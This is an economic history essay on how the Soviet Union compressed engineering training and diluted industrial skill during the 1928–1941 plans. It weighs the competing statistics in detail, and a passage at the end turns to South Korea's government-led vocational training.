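Meiji Japan's engineering college trained its students for six years, and Japan did not have 14,000 engineers until 1920. The Soviet Union's first five-year plan, which ran from October 1928 to the end of 1932, put the shortage of engineers alone at 15,000 (Lozin, 2024, *Formation of the system of training and staffing of industrial enterprises*). The government could not wait for ordinary courses to fill this gap, so it shortened some courses, narrowed most of them, admitted far more students, and promoted people into engineering posts before they had qualified.

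These measures together make up compressed training. With them, the Soviet Union risked handing engineers' diplomas to technicians across an entire profession.

### The engineers of 1928

Soviet industry employed about 18,000 engineers in 1928, according to Vidumsky's *From Inzhener to ITR* (2011), which draws on earlier historians. Vyacheslav Molotov, one of Stalin's closest allies, put the number of Communists among them at 138, a figure Fitzpatrick cites in *Stalin and the Making of a New Elite, 1928-1939*. Vidumsky puts the number of engineers in Russia at the time of the 1917 revolution at about 15,000, when Britain had some 40,000.

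Engineers usually trained for five years at a higher technical institute, and technicians for three or four years at a *tekhnikum*, a specialized secondary school. The *praktiki*, who ranked below them, held engineering or technical posts without the formal qualification and had learned on the job.

Most of the 18,000 had begun their careers under the tsar, and the Communists called them "bourgeois specialists". A typical factory had a Communist director, often a former worker with little schooling, and a non-party engineer who understood the machinery. Fitzpatrick writes that the two often got along well, with the engineer making the decisions and the director signing the papers.

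The party was alarmed that only 138 Communists worked as engineers in industry in 1928, but that number is useless as the base for a growth rate. By early 1933, some 70,000 Communists were studying engineering, about 500 times as many, while the country's total supply of engineers had grown far more slowly.

A count of Soviet technical specialists for 1930 is probably usable only for its proportions. According to Lozin, who cites the Soviet author A. I. Beilin, the country had about 100,000 specialists that year: 24,100 with higher education, 27,500 with secondary education and 48,400 praktiki. Because these figures add up to exactly 100,000, the original most likely gave percentages (24.1, 27.5 and 48.4) that someone later read as thousands.

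The proportions are believable, though factories varied widely. Lozin's figures for the Stalingrad tractor plant in 1930 show 38 people with higher education, 55 with secondary education and 33 praktiki. At the Barricades arms works in the same city, half of the 132 technical staff had higher education.

### The decisions of 1928 and 1929

In March 1928 the state prosecutor announced that a group of mining engineers from Shakhty, in the Donbass coalfield, would stand trial for sabotage. Stalin concluded from the affair that the party needed its own engineers, because the old ones were potential agents of foreign powers and Communist managers, who knew nothing about technology, had let themselves be fooled.

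In July 1928 the Central Committee ordered the party to send 1,000 members to engineering schools and set a quota of 65% for workers and their children at the new schools. In the previous academic year, workers had made up 26.5% of students in higher education. Vidumsky reports that the share at the engineering schools was eventually closer to 79%. In November 1929 a second resolution called for further expansion and still more workers and Communists.

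Participants in the July meeting also argued over who should run the technical institutes. Stalin's opponents on this point forced a compromise, but by 1930 most institutes had passed in stages from the education authorities to the industrial ones. Each institute now trained people for the branch of industry that controlled it. That branch wanted specialists quickly and had little reason to fund the teaching of theory it did not immediately need.

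In the Russian republic, by far the largest in the Soviet Union, the number of institutes rose from 90 in 1927/28 to 493 in 1932/33, according to a 1958 statistical handbook on education in the republic. The number of students nearly tripled, from 114,200 to 331,800, so the average institute shrank from about 1,270 students to about 670. Many of the new institutes were formed by splitting old ones. The Mendeleev chemical institute in Moscow, for example, split into several schools soon after 1931. Student numbers are therefore a much better guide to training capacity than the number of institutes.

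### Shorter and narrower courses

Institutes shortened the five-year course when the need for engineers was desperate. Vidumsky describes constant pressure between 1928 and 1931 for faster and more specialized training.

Perhaps a quarter of the 170,000 people who graduated during the plan, from 1928 to 1932, took a shortened course. This estimate covers all fields and starts from the number of students in 1927/28. Russia had 65% of all Soviet students in specialized secondary schools that year. If it had the same share of students in higher education, the whole country had about 175,000 of them. If three quarters of those eventually graduated, which is close to the rate for later classes, they would account for some 130,000 of the plan's graduates. The other 40,000 must have started in the autumn of 1928 or later and finished in little more than four years at most, though some of them probably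 studied subjects that had never taken five years.

The politically favoured recruits do not seem to have had especially short courses. Fitzpatrick gives dates for several who later reached high office. Aleksei Kosygin, a future prime minister, attended a textile institute from 1930 to 1935. Aleksei Chuianov studied from 1929 to 1934, and Nikolai Patolichev from 1931 to 1937. These men had more schooling than most recruits, and those with less may well have had shorter courses.

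Training became narrower for nearly all engineering students. Before 1929, Russian engineers had hardly specialized. By 1936 the institutes offered about 900 specialties, more than 111 of them in machine design. Locomotive design and railway car design, for example, were separate degrees. The new courses also dropped business economics, because planners, not engineers, would now decide which technology to use and what it should cost.

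Zara Witkin, an American construction engineer, attended a technical council in 1932 and was horrified that none of the engineers there could work out the cost of a building or the quantity of materials it required. Witkin left the Soviet Union disillusioned, but factory managers also complained that many new engineers were "on the level of technicians".

### Workers in the lecture hall and in engineering posts

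Admission quotas for workers were of little use when few workers had finished secondary school. The main remedy was the *rabfak*, a preparatory faculty that gave adult workers enough schooling to enter higher education. Trade unions also ran preparatory courses, but by December 1930 union officials were complaining that the industrial authorities had delayed college admission for thousands of people who had completed them.

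The best-known recruits were the "Thousanders", whom the party and the unions selected in batches. The party sent almost 10,000 Communists to engineering and other colleges between 1928 and 1931. The unions sent another 5,000 to 6,000 Communist workers and almost 4,000 workers from outside the party. Many more applied on their own. At the start of 1933, 106,000 Communists were in higher education, and almost two thirds of them were studying engineering. The figure of 10,000 covers the party's Thousanders and the figure of 110,000 covers all Communist students, though Vidumsky treats them as conflicting estimates of party recruitment.

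The rush into higher education began in the winter of 1929–30. One reason was that new places had opened. Another, Fitzpatrick suggests, was that a young Communist who stayed at work might now have to go to the countryside to force peasants into collective farms, or to a remote building site such as Magnitogorsk. She estimates that about 150,000 Communists and workers enrolled in this way. Most were not due to graduate until 1935 to 1937, years after the first five-year plan ended.

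The new factories needed staff sooner. *Vydvizhenie*, the promotion of workers, therefore also moved people directly from the workbench into responsible posts. Between 1928 and 1933, 140,638 workers made this move, and most of them learned on the job to be technicians, engineers or managers in industry. Vidumsky reports that *praktiki*, people who held technical posts without formal training, met more than half of the need for new technicians during the first five-year plan. So most of the compression came from appointing people before they were trained, if they were trained at all.

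### What the trials cost

The Shakhty trial opened in May 1928 with 53 defendants. The court acquitted four, sent 38 to prison and sentenced 11 to death. The state executed five of the 11. Many defendants had confessed, some apparently under threats or torture, and one tried to withdraw his confession in court. In late 1930 a second show trial accused senior engineers of forming an "Industrial Party" that planned to seize power and put engineers in charge of the country.

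Official Soviet sources put the number of engineers arrested between 1928 and 1932 at 2,000, and the highest estimate is 7,000. That is equivalent to 11% to 39% of the 18,000 engineers who could train newcomers in 1928.

The number of engineers in industry rose to 74,000 by the end of the plan. With no losses, each engineer from 1928 would have had three newcomers to supervise. If 2,000 of them disappeared, each of the rest had nearly four, and if 7,000 disappeared, nearly six. The arrests therefore damaged supervision far more than headcount.

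Some of the skill remained in use. The secret police put some of the prisoners to work, and Stalingrad's factories employed specialists whom the authorities had barred from the central regions. Colleges repeatedly had to reorganize and rewrite their curricula, and local party branches wasted effort expelling "bourgeois" students, who transferred elsewhere.

The purge of 1937–38 removed many industrial managers and party officials but largely spared recent graduates. An internal government survey of January 1941 found 152,000 people in responsible or specialist posts who had graduated between 1928 and 1932. They made up 89% of all graduates of those years, even though the survey did not cover the army, the security police or the party's own offices.

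### Foreign engineers and foreign designs

The Soviet Union also imported expertise, mostly in the form of complete factories. Albert Kahn's architectural firm in Detroit designed the Stalingrad tractor plant, and in 1929 Ford agreed to help build a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod. According to a study that Lozin cites, the government signed 170 technical assistance contracts with foreign companies between 1923 and 1933, worth 93 million rubles in total. The Great Depression made it easier to recruit Western engineers, because many had lost their jobs.

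Estimates of how many foreign specialists came to Stalingrad depend on who counts as a resident. One historian counts about 364 during the first five-year plan, of whom only 69 were engineers and technicians. Another writes that 500 American and 50 German engineers came to the Soviet Union to build the tractor plant alone. Lozin attributes the gap to people who stayed just long enough to set up equipment. Even 69 was a large number locally, since the tractor plant had only 131 Soviet engineering and technical staff in 1930, when it needed 473. The foreigners began to leave by 1933, and by 1938 no more than 59 foreign specialists of any kind remained.

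Foreign designs made narrow training less harmful. Shimkin (1955), in *Russia's Engineers*, argued that Soviet technical education trained large numbers of supervisors for routine manufacturing, and that this worked as long as the country could borrow its innovations from the West. Someone who knows only one type of furnace can run a steel shop that a German firm designed, but would struggle to design the next one.

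### The partial reversal

Stalin changed course in a June 1931 speech, rehabilitating the old specialists and hinting at an end to the mass recruitment of workers into full-time higher education. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who had taken charge of industry the previous November, had wanted the specialists back for months. A September 1932 decree restored entrance examinations and criticized the pursuit of numbers at the expense of quality. The new policy took full effect when the colleges were reorganized in 1933, and a 1936 decree tightened standards further.

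In January 1933 Ordzhonikidze warned against promoting new engineers too fast. He wanted them to start as assistant foremen and work their way up. The graduates of late 1937 had entered in 1931 and 1932, so they had studied for five or six years. But narrow specialization largely survived. According to Vidumsky, standards for admission and graduation also stayed very low through the first half of the 1930s.

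The government also tried to educate people it had already promoted. In 1934 a party congress decreed that all industrial managers should pass a "technical minimum" examination. In heavy industry, 2,386 passed the following year. One shop head, promoted from manual work in 1930, had last attended school 34 years before the course. Afterwards he could follow technical discussions at his plant but was still well below the level of a technician.

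### Counting the engineers

No single series covers the whole period, so the table combines several kinds of count. Many of the figures include doctors, teachers and other graduates as well as engineers.

| Date | Who was counted | Coverage | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927/28 | Students in higher education | Russian republic, all fields | 114,200 | Russian education handbook |
| 1932/33 | Students in higher education | Russian republic, all fields | 331,800 | Russian education handbook |
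| 1927/28 | Students in specialized secondary schools | Soviet Union, all fields | 189,000 | Soviet yearbook for 1956 |
| 1940/41 | Students in specialized secondary schools | Soviet Union, all fields | 975,000 | Soviet yearbook for 1956 |
| 1928–32 | Graduates of higher education | Soviet Union, all fields | 170,000 | Fitzpatrick |
| 1933–37 | Graduates of higher education | Soviet Union, all fields | 370,000 | Fitzpatrick |
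| 1928–32 | Graduates in engineering | Soviet Union | about 60,000 | Vidumsky |
| 1928 | Engineers in industry | Soviet Union | 18,000 | Vidumsky |
| End of 1932 | Engineers in industry | Soviet Union | 74,000 | Vidumsky |
| Late 1930s | All engineers | Soviet Union | over 250,000 | Vidumsky |
| January 1941 | Engineers with diplomas | Russian republic, civilians | 190,500 | Russian yearbook for 1962 |
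| January 1941 | Technicians with diplomas | Russian republic, civilians | 214,300 | Russian yearbook for 1962 |

Russia had 65% of the Soviet Union's secondary technical students. If it also had 65% of the engineers, the Soviet Union had about 290,000 engineers with diplomas in January 1941. This fits well with the figure of over 250,000 for the late 1930s.

The number of engineers in 1928 is much harder to establish. Vidumsky gives 18,000 in one place as the number in industry and in another as the number in the whole profession. Both cannot be right, because engineers also worked on railways and building sites, in government offices and in colleges. In 1962 only 32% of Russia's engineers worked in industrial enterprises. If the share was the same in 1928, and 18,000 engineers worked in industry, the country had about 57,000 in all. That is probably too high, since research and design institutes,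 which employed more than a quarter of Russia's engineers in 1962, were far less developed in 1928. The true figure is presumably between 18,000 and 57,000.

| Measure | Period | Growth factor | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-education students, Russia | 1927/28–1932/33 | 2.9 | 23.8% | 3.2 |
| Specialized secondary students, Soviet Union | 1927/28–1940/41 | 5.2 | 13.5% | 5.5 |
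| Engineers in industry, with or without diplomas | October 1928–end of 1932 | 4.1 | 39.5% | 2.1 |
| Engineers with diplomas, from a stock of 18,000 | 1928–January 1941 | 16.1 | 26.1% | 3.0 |
| Engineers with diplomas, from a stock of 57,000 | 1928–January 1941 | 5.1 | 14.5% | 5.1 |

The fastest rate, 39.5%, describes people in engineering posts during the first plan. For diploma holders over the same four years, the rate depends on the starting stock. Adding 60,000 graduates to 18,000 engineers gives growth of 41% a year, but adding them to 57,000 gives only 18%, and neither calculation allows for deaths or arrests. The most reasonable range for diploma holders over the whole period to 1941 is 16 to 21% a year, assuming a starting stock of 30,000 to 50,000 engineers.

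Without official dropout rates, one can estimate dropout by comparing student numbers with later graduates. Russia's 331,800 students in 1932/33 imply about 510,000 in the whole Soviet Union. Nearly all who finished on time should have graduated by the end of 1937, yet the country produced only 370,000 graduates from 1933 to 1937. So about 27% failed to finish, much as in Hungary in the 1950s. The estimate could be off in either direction, because some students finished late while others entered after 1932 and still graduated by 1937. But it does not suggest the mass dropout of worker-students that trade-union leaders predicted in early 1929.

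### The dispute over the statistics

Soviet officials had reasons to exaggerate. Education authorities had targets to meet, and the five-year plans treated new specialists as a form of output. Vidumsky thinks the official recruitment figures are probably inflated, and Fitzpatrick accepts that the graduate totals may be too high. She partly defends those totals, which come from a 1940 handbook whose compilers had corrected some exaggerated earlier figures.

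The survey of January 1941 is a useful check on the official total of 170,000 graduates, because the government made it for its own use and did not publish it at the time. If it really found 152,000 people who had graduated from 1928 to 1932, the official total cannot be far wrong. The government seems unlikely to have inflated it as much as its harvest or production figures.

The number of engineers among these graduates is more doubtful. Vidumsky takes the figure of about 60,000 from the historian Kendall Bailes. But Ordzhonikidze told the Central Committee in January 1933 that more than 20,000 engineers had graduated between 1929 and 1932. The one-year difference between the periods cannot explain a gap this large.

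The larger figure of 60,000 engineers is more plausible. It is 35% of all graduates, close to engineers' 36% share of Russia's specialists with higher education in January 1941. Twenty thousand would be only 12%, which is strangely low for a campaign that put engineering first. Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, may have meant only the engineers who came to work there.

Careless use of the figures has caused as much trouble as inflation. Vidumsky describes the 170,000 graduates as engineers and technicians, although Fitzpatrick's total covers every civilian field, including medicine and teaching. He also reports that the number of professionals employed by the state rose from 63,000 at the start of the plan to 119,000 at the end. This increase of 56,000 is the same as the increase in engineers in industry. If both sets of figures were correct as labeled, the state would have gained no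 extra doctors, teachers or agronomists in four years, so at least one set must cover a narrower group than its label.

### Engineers or job titles

Critics of the programme can point out that Soviet officials increasingly wrote of the "engineering-technical worker", or ITR, a category that included engineers and technicians. At Stalingrad's Red October steelworks in 1933, three quarters of the engineering and technical staff had only lower, non-technical schooling, and the works newspaper described most of this group as barely literate. Promoting a foreman to an engineering or technical post increased the number of technical staff without adding any skill.

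The plants suffered from a lack of skilled people. In 1930 the steelworks newspaper complained that two "illiterate" foremen in the bridge workshop could not cope, but that nobody could replace them. In 1935 Stalin said that the country would get two or three times as much from its new technology if it had enough people who could handle it.

Yet many of the hastily trained engineers improved. John Scott, an American welder at Magnitogorsk from 1932 to 1938, worked under Syemichkin, who had graduated in 1932 after a superficial course. Scott thought him ill-educated but hard-working, and Syemichkin later became the plant's assistant chief engineer. Fitzpatrick argues that the new men's record in the Second World War and postwar reconstruction shows they were much more competent than most people would have predicted in 1938. This evidence is indirect, since a country can win a war despite poor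 engineers, but the Soviet Union did run a large modern industry with few foreigners left to help.

The critics are largely right about the first plan, when promotion filled far more posts than college graduates did. They are less convincing about the years after 1933, when most of the new diploma holders graduated, many after five years of study. A severe adjustment would count all 60,000 engineering graduates of the first plan as technicians. This would lower the 1941 stock from 290,000 to 230,000 and growth since 1928 from 16–21% a year to 14–19%, a smaller change than the uncertainty about the starting stock produces.

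Some of the best-trained graduates hardly worked as engineers. In the last quarter of 1937 the colleges produced 12,520 graduates, 57% of them engineers. The party and government appointed more than 2,000 of these graduates, almost all engineers, directly to high positions in industry, government, education and the party. More than a quarter of the new engineers began their careers as plant directors, chief engineers, officials or other senior staff. Leonid Brezhnev, who graduated from a metallurgical institute in 1935, worked only briefly as an engineer before he became deputy chairman of a city council in 1937.

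## Dilution of skill among Soviet industrial workers

The new engineers built and ran plants that needed millions of workers, most of whom had never been inside a factory. According to Kucherenko, a Soviet historian of vocational training, 85 to 90% of new workers in 1932/33 had never held a job before. Skill dilution is the fall in a workforce's average skill when newcomers arrive faster than the factory can train them.

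How fast the number of workers grew is also uncertain. *Some Details of Growth* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) puts employment in large-scale industry at 2.97 million in 1928 and 8.06 million in 1933, or growth of 22.1% a year. Over the same five years, employment in small workshops fell from 2.41 million to 0.59 million. Some craftsmen moved to factories, but officials also relabelled small bakeries and flour mills as large-scale industry. Combined employment grew by 10.0% a year, from 5.38 million to 8.65 million. These figures are full-time equivalents, and in 1928/29 the average person in small-scale industry worked only about 16 weeks, so part of the remaining growth came from existing craftsmen working all year.

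### How newcomers learned a trade

The table gives the main routes into skilled work. Most of the figures come from Kucherenko, who repeats official totals without much doubt.

| Route | Course length | Reported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Factory apprenticeship schools (FZU) before the 1933 reform | 2 to 4 years | 153,300 pupils in 1927/28; 975,000 in 1931 |
| FZU schools after the 1933 reform | 6 months; from 1935 up to 18 months or 2 years in complex trades | About 2 million graduates in 1928–37, including those of the longer courses |
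| Central Institute of Labour | Short courses in basic operations | Over 500,000 workers |
| Brigade and individual apprenticeship | Varied by trade and plant | About 2.5 million in industry, 1928–37 |
| "Technical minimum" courses | Varied; ended in a state examination | 797,050 examination passes by December 1935 |
| State Labour Reserves, from October 1940 | 6 months to 2 years | About 500,000 recruits between January and May 1941 |

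The FZU schools belonged to factories and took apprentices of 14 or 15. Nearing (1926) reported in *Professional Schools* that the apprentices spent about half their time in class and half in the factory. Entry was not very selective. In an account published by Centropa, an oral-history archive, a Leningrad teenager with five years of schooling went to the labour office in August 1929, claimed to be 14 and was told to grow up. Two days later the teenager claimed to be 15, and the office offered a place to train as a metalworker.

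Graduates of the early schools seem to have been skilled. Soviet factories placed workers in numbered wage grades, with higher numbers for more skill. A survey of ten FZU schools in 1924–25 found that 52% of their metalworking graduates started in grade 5 or 6. In a separate survey of about 20,000 adolescents working in industry, 62% were in grades 1 and 2, and only 7% were in grade 5 or higher. Many of those adolescents were still learning, so the comparison somewhat overstates the schools' advantage.

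Aleksei Gastev, who directed the Central Institute of Labour in Moscow, thought the FZU schools too slow, too theoretical and too expensive. His institute divided each job into operations, studied the effort each took, and taught workers to use their tools without unnecessary movements. It aimed to teach only the first stage of a skill. Kucherenko sides with the schools, writing that workers with short training were faster at first in a narrow operation but that FZU graduates overtook them after a little practice.

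The government moved towards Gastev's position anyway. In August 1933 Ordzhonikidze cut the FZU course to six months, with 80% of the time spent at the machine. One reason was that so many graduates left the shop floor. In 1932 they made up more than a third of new students at heavy industry's own colleges and technical schools, so the drive to train engineers was taking skilled workers away from the factories. The new rules required graduates to stay in production for at least three years. But six months proved too short for complicated machinery, and in August 1935 the government allowed longer courses again.

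The training staff was another weak point. In December 1927, 88% of the FZU schools' workshop instructors had only lower or home education. That need not matter much for teaching lathe work, but the expansion then used up the supply of experienced instructors. In 1933, former FZU pupils made up 56% of instructors in the Urals. The schools reported that about 99% of pupils passed in 1933/34, but they were competing in a national contest for the best results at the time, so the pass rate is weak evidence of what pupils had learned.

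Most people learned at work, either from a single skilled worker or in a brigade, a small team that trained its own newcomers. The instructor received extra pay. In June 1932 the government also made training in a "technical minimum" compulsory for workers who operated complex machinery. The examination covered 255 trades. Six million workers enrolled in the first stage within two years, but only a small fraction of that number had passed the examination by the end of 1935.

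Adding up the official totals does not give the number of skilled workers. Kucherenko writes that 11 million people trained for "mass professions" during the first five-year plan alone, more than worked in industry in 1933. The total must include farm and transport workers, or count people who took several courses more than once. It also covers any trade, however simple.

By 1940 there were too few volunteers, so the State Labour Reserves drafted people aged 14 to 17 into training. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, each collective farm had to send two for every 100 adult members. In towns, secondary-school pupils were drafted only if their marks were below "good". *700,000 youths put in Red labor corps* (The Pittsburgh Press, May 1941) reported that the government had ordered a further call-up of 700,000 for August, by which time Germany had invaded. No one could have completed even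 the shortest course by January 1941, so the 439,000 graduates sometimes credited to the system for that month were probably either people already in older schools that the Reserves had taken over, or planned graduations.

### The aircraft industry

Aircraft factories provide unusually direct evidence of dilution. Their employment reportedly grew by 230% from 1930 to 1931. Defects rose from 4.2% to 7.8% of output, and labour productivity fell by 14.5%. Between 1929 and 1931, the share of highly skilled workers fell from 8.5% to 2%, and the share of medium-skilled workers fell from 48% to 28%.

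The table converts shares into numbers of people, starting from a workforce of 100, because shares alone can make this look like a collapse of skill. The last column assumes that employment rose *to* 230% of its earlier level, not *by* 230%, since writers and translators often confuse the two.

| Skill group | Starting number | 1931, if employment rose by 230% | 1931, if employment rose to 230% |
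|---|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled | 8.5 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Medium-skilled | 48.0 | 92.4 | 64.4 |
| Less skilled | 43.5 | 231.0 | 161.0 |
| All | 100.0 | 330.0 | 230.0 |

If employment rose by 230%, the number of medium-skilled workers nearly doubled while their share fell by twenty percentage points. The combined number of highly and medium-skilled workers rose by 75%, which is fast but much slower than the growth in total employment. These figures assume that factories did not lower their standard for "medium-skilled" as they hired more workers.

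The apparent loss of highly skilled workers is less certain because the skill shares start in 1929, while the employment figure starts in 1930. The number of highly skilled workers fell only if the workforce in 1931 was less than 4.25 times its 1929 size. If employment had grown by 29% between 1929 and 1930, and then by 230%, their number would not have fallen. The employment figure may also include engineers and office staff, whom the skill shares leave out.

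The ratio of less skilled to highly skilled workers measures dilution without needing an employment figure. In the industry, it rose from about five to one in 1929 to 35 to one in 1931. A toolmaker who had supervised five people could hardly supervise 35 as closely, which may help explain the defects.

Even so, the factories produced 2.8 times as much, with 3.3 times the staff and 14.5% lower productivity. After subtracting defects, output was still 2.7 times as large. If the existing workers had kept up their old pace, the average newcomer would have produced 79% as much as an existing worker. That is surprisingly high for people with so little training, and new machines or simpler tasks probably account for some of it. Dilution worked well for a government that wanted aircraft quickly, at least as long as defective parts did not reach the air force.

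In 1934 the head of the Soviet air force reported that Soviet engines and aircraft did not last as long as British ones, and blamed their frequent breakdowns mainly on design and manufacturing flaws.

In the second half of the 1930s the industry changed the work to suit less skilled workers. Soviet officials who studied American factories noticed that stamping and mechanized riveting required less skill than shaping parts by hand. One engine plant introduced a conveyor in September 1936. By the summer of 1937 it needed 52% less time to build one of its engines than in February 1936, and the average wage grade of its assembly workers, a measure of their skill, had fallen from 4 to 3.5.

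Dilution returned when the aircraft industry expanded again in 1939. By that November, more than half of its workers had worked in aircraft factories for two years or less. Plants assigned each newcomer to an experienced instructor, then moved newcomers into groups of up to ten to practise a few operations. This worked only while there were enough instructors. In the first quarter of 1942, during the wartime evacuation, one factory took on 9,278 new workers and trained 314 of them. Workers who learned a few operations on one machine had trouble when a manager moved them to another.

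### Turnover and broken machines

Many workers left before their factories could benefit from training them. Filtzer (1996), in *Labor Discipline, the Use of Work Time, and the Decline of the Soviet System*, calculates that in 1930–31 the average industrial worker changed jobs every seven or eight months. In coal mining and construction the average stay was four to six months. At the industrial average, a factory with 1,000 workers had to hire about 1,600 people a year to stay the same size.

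Workers changed factories in search of food, housing and better pay. A fitter who moved was still a fitter, so turnover did not destroy skill the way death or emigration does. But the old factory lost someone who knew its machines, and the new one had to train the worker on its own. A farm boy who had learned a single operation had little skill to take with him.

The government responded with increasingly harsh laws. In 1930 it banned factories from hiring people who had quit their previous job, and from November 1932 absentees lost their jobs, factory housing and ration cards. In June 1940 it made quitting without permission a crime. The average stay in industry had already lengthened to fourteen months by 1936. The earlier laws may have contributed, but so may the recovery of living standards from their collapse in the early 1930s, and managers often helped workers evade the rules.

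Inexperienced workers also broke machines, many of them imported. The American magazine *Time* reported 2,789 breakdowns in four months at the Stalingrad tractor plant. The plant fell 47,000 tractors short of its 1930 target of 50,000, and the government gave its workers a mock "Order of the Camel". Some of its early tractors reportedly failed after about seventy hours. Cholakhyan (2007), in *Problems of Development of New Mechanics on Stalingrad Tractor Factory*, treats the plant's troubles as reflecting all the contradictions of the first Five-Year Plan.

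Poor training was only one cause. An American mechanic at the plant complained that managers had the tool shop making tractor parts instead of tools. The British trade magazine Commercial Motor, in *New Light on the Soviet Industry*, blamed poor metal for thousands of worthless early tractors. The inexperience of peasant workers is unlikely to explain all of these problems, because Leningrad's Putilov works had similar trouble despite having built machinery since long before the revolution. *Answering for Bacchanalia* (2002), a history of the Putilov tractor programme, describes seven straight months of missed quotas and tractors that often broke down on their first outing.

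### The recovery of productivity

Official figures show hardly any loss of productivity from the dilution of skill. Kucherenko reports that labour productivity grew by 11.5% a year from 1928 to 1936, which would have multiplied it by 2.4. Nutter and colleagues built their own index of output from the quantities of individual products and found much slower growth. In their figures, output per person fell by 1.5% a year from 1928 to 1933, then rose by 7.0% a year until 1937. Over the nine years it gained 22%, or 2.2% a year.

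| Industry | Output per person, 1928–33 (% a year) | Output per person, 1933–37 (% a year) | Total change, 1928–37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | −1.5 | 7.0 | +22% |
| Metals | −2.7 | 21.8 | +92% |
| Chemicals | −5.5 | 14.4 | +29% |
| Textiles and allied products | −2.9 | 3.8 | 0% |
| Food and allied products | −4.1 | 5.1 | −1% |
| Construction materials | −7.4 | 9.2 | −3% |

The table leaves out machinery, whose output is especially hard to measure. Nutter and colleagues' series for machinery and allied products falls during the first plan and then rises steeply, while their series for civilian machinery alone grows by 17.5% a year during the first plan and by 3.5% a year afterward.

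The fall in the first row may not show dilution at all, because output per hour rose by 1.3% a year from 1928 to 1933, which implies that people worked about 13% fewer hours by the end. But the quality of many goods deteriorated, especially consumer goods between 1928 and 1932, so an index that ignores quality overstates productivity. These two errors have opposite effects, and nobody can say with much confidence which is larger.

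### A passing cost or lasting waste

Optimists think dilution caused a few years of scrap and broken machines, after which factories had a trained workforce. Kucherenko holds that by the mid-1930s workers' skill had largely caught up with the needs of their jobs, and cites a rise in the share of skilled and highly skilled workers in industry from 18.5% in 1925 to 40.5% in 1937. But the same article also cites the 1926 census, in which 59.4% of industrial workers were skilled. If the number of workers grew 2.5 times, as Kucherenko reports for 1928 to early 1936, the number of skilled workers grew 5.5 times starting from the 1925 share, or 1.7 times starting from the 1926 share. Over ten years, those increases average 18.5% and 5.5% a year. The definitions of "skilled" must differ, and until someone reconciles them, neither rate is a safe measure of how fast skill grew.

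Filtzer sees much more lasting damage. Soviet planners broke production into tiny operations, officially because peasants could not master anything more complex, but Filtzer thinks the more important motive was control over the workforce. Workers on piece rates then exceeded their own targets whether or not anyone needed the parts, while others spent hours looking for tools or waiting for a machine setter. Because factories wasted so much labour, managers hoarded workers, which made labour scarce and gave workers little reason to fear dismissal. In Filtzer's account, this cycle continued for decades after Stalin's death, long after the sons of peasants had become experienced workers.

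Productivity recovered after 1933, so dilution had not permanently stopped its growth. The recovery is weaker evidence that workers had learned their jobs. Newcomers entered every branch of industry, so if learning had driven the recovery, output per person would probably have risen substantially in nearly all of them. It nearly doubled in metals, where the plans had concentrated investment, but only returned to about its 1928 level in textiles, food and construction materials. Nutter and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to timing, because managers first crowded workers into existing plants and later moved them into new, better-equipped ones. Shortages of cotton or grain could also have held back textiles and food, so the comparison between industries is only suggestive.

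Productivity growth cannot refute Filtzer either, because his claim is about how much better the factories could have done. Output per worker can rise by 7% a year in a plant that still wastes a third of every shift. Direct observation of work is more useful. In February 1941, observers at one aircraft plant timed six workers over a shift and a half, or 660 minutes. The busiest worked for 494 minutes and the least busy, a milling machine operator, for 262. He lost some of the time to fetching tools and setting up his machine. Six people are a tiny sample, but more training would not have reduced the time he spent fetching tools.

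Later figures are somewhat more consistent with Filtzer's view. From 1937 to 1940, output per person grew by only 1.4% a year despite much longer working hours, and output per hour fell by 5.8% a year. Siegel, in *Soviet Labor Productivity*, estimated that output per worker in 1950 was probably no higher than in 1940, and argued that peculiarities of the Soviet system would keep the country from getting the full benefit of its training programmes. However, purges, mobilization and the German invasion disrupted those years, and the expansion from 1939 brought in another wave of untrained people. Galenson (1956), in *Industrial training in the Soviet Union*, had no doubt that the training contributed importantly to Soviet growth, but found its success hard to judge without benchmarks.

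## Compulsory training and engineering education in South Korea

Soviet factories hired peasants first and trained them afterwards, if at all. South Korea tried to plan further ahead. From 1962 its government drew up five-year economic plans, estimated how many skilled people each would need, and expanded training to match. When companies trained too few workers, the government compelled them to train more.

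Such planning depends on good forecasts, because a training centre takes years to build and an industry can change direction in months. It also depends on employers, who have to hire the trainees and often teach them. Korea's government had a lot of power over employers, but its forecasts were much less reliable.

### A literate country short of technicians

In the early 1960s Korea was one of the world's poorest countries, with an income of less than $100 a head and more than 60% of its workers on farms. Yet 96% of children attended primary school, according to Ra's *Government-led Vocational Training System and its Lessons* (2012). The World Bank's *Korea Education Sector Memorandum* (1977) puts adult literacy at 22% in 1945 and 89% in 1966. Ra cites an illiteracy rate of 4.1% for 1958, which is hard to reconcile with the Bank's figure, but on either estimate most young adults could read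 a manual. Korea could therefore train craftsmen without waiting for a generation to go through school.

After Japanese rule ended in 1945, craftsmen took short courses that led to a licensing examination. Employers could also take apprentices under a government ordinance, but few did. Vocational schools lacked equipment and competent teachers, and most families preferred academic ones. A survey found 279,670 craftsmen in industry and services in 1961, and planners expected the country to need 485,293 by 1966. Meeting that need would have required adding about 41,000 craftsmen a year, a growth rate of 11.7%.

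Engineers and technicians were much scarcer than craftsmen. Park's *Science and Technology Human Resource Capacity for Economic Growth* gives the ratio of engineers to technicians to craftsmen in the 1960s as 1 to 1.3 to 33. Given the number of craftsmen in 1961, that ratio implies about 8,500 engineers and 11,000 technicians. The government wanted a ratio of 1 to 5 to 25, which would have required 56,000 technicians for the same number of craftsmen, five times as many.

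Korean job titles make these figures easy to misread. Officials classed people with four-year degrees as scientists or engineers and graduates of two-year colleges as "field engineers". They often used "technician" for a craftsman from a training centre. The training system that Park presents as the answer to the technician shortage produced mostly craftsmen.

### From subsidies to compulsion

The government began to consider a national training system in 1961 but did not pass the Vocational Training Act until 1967. The commerce and education ministries objected, and consultations with employers' organizations dragged on. The act left three-year technical schooling to the Ministry of Education and made the Office of Labor responsible for short practical courses. When companies trained people in their own plants, the government paid part or all of the cost under the act.

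Subsidies made sense because trained workers could leave. A company that teaches someone to weld pays for the course, and a competitor can then hire the welder by offering slightly higher wages. Companies that expect this will train fewer people than industry as a whole needs.

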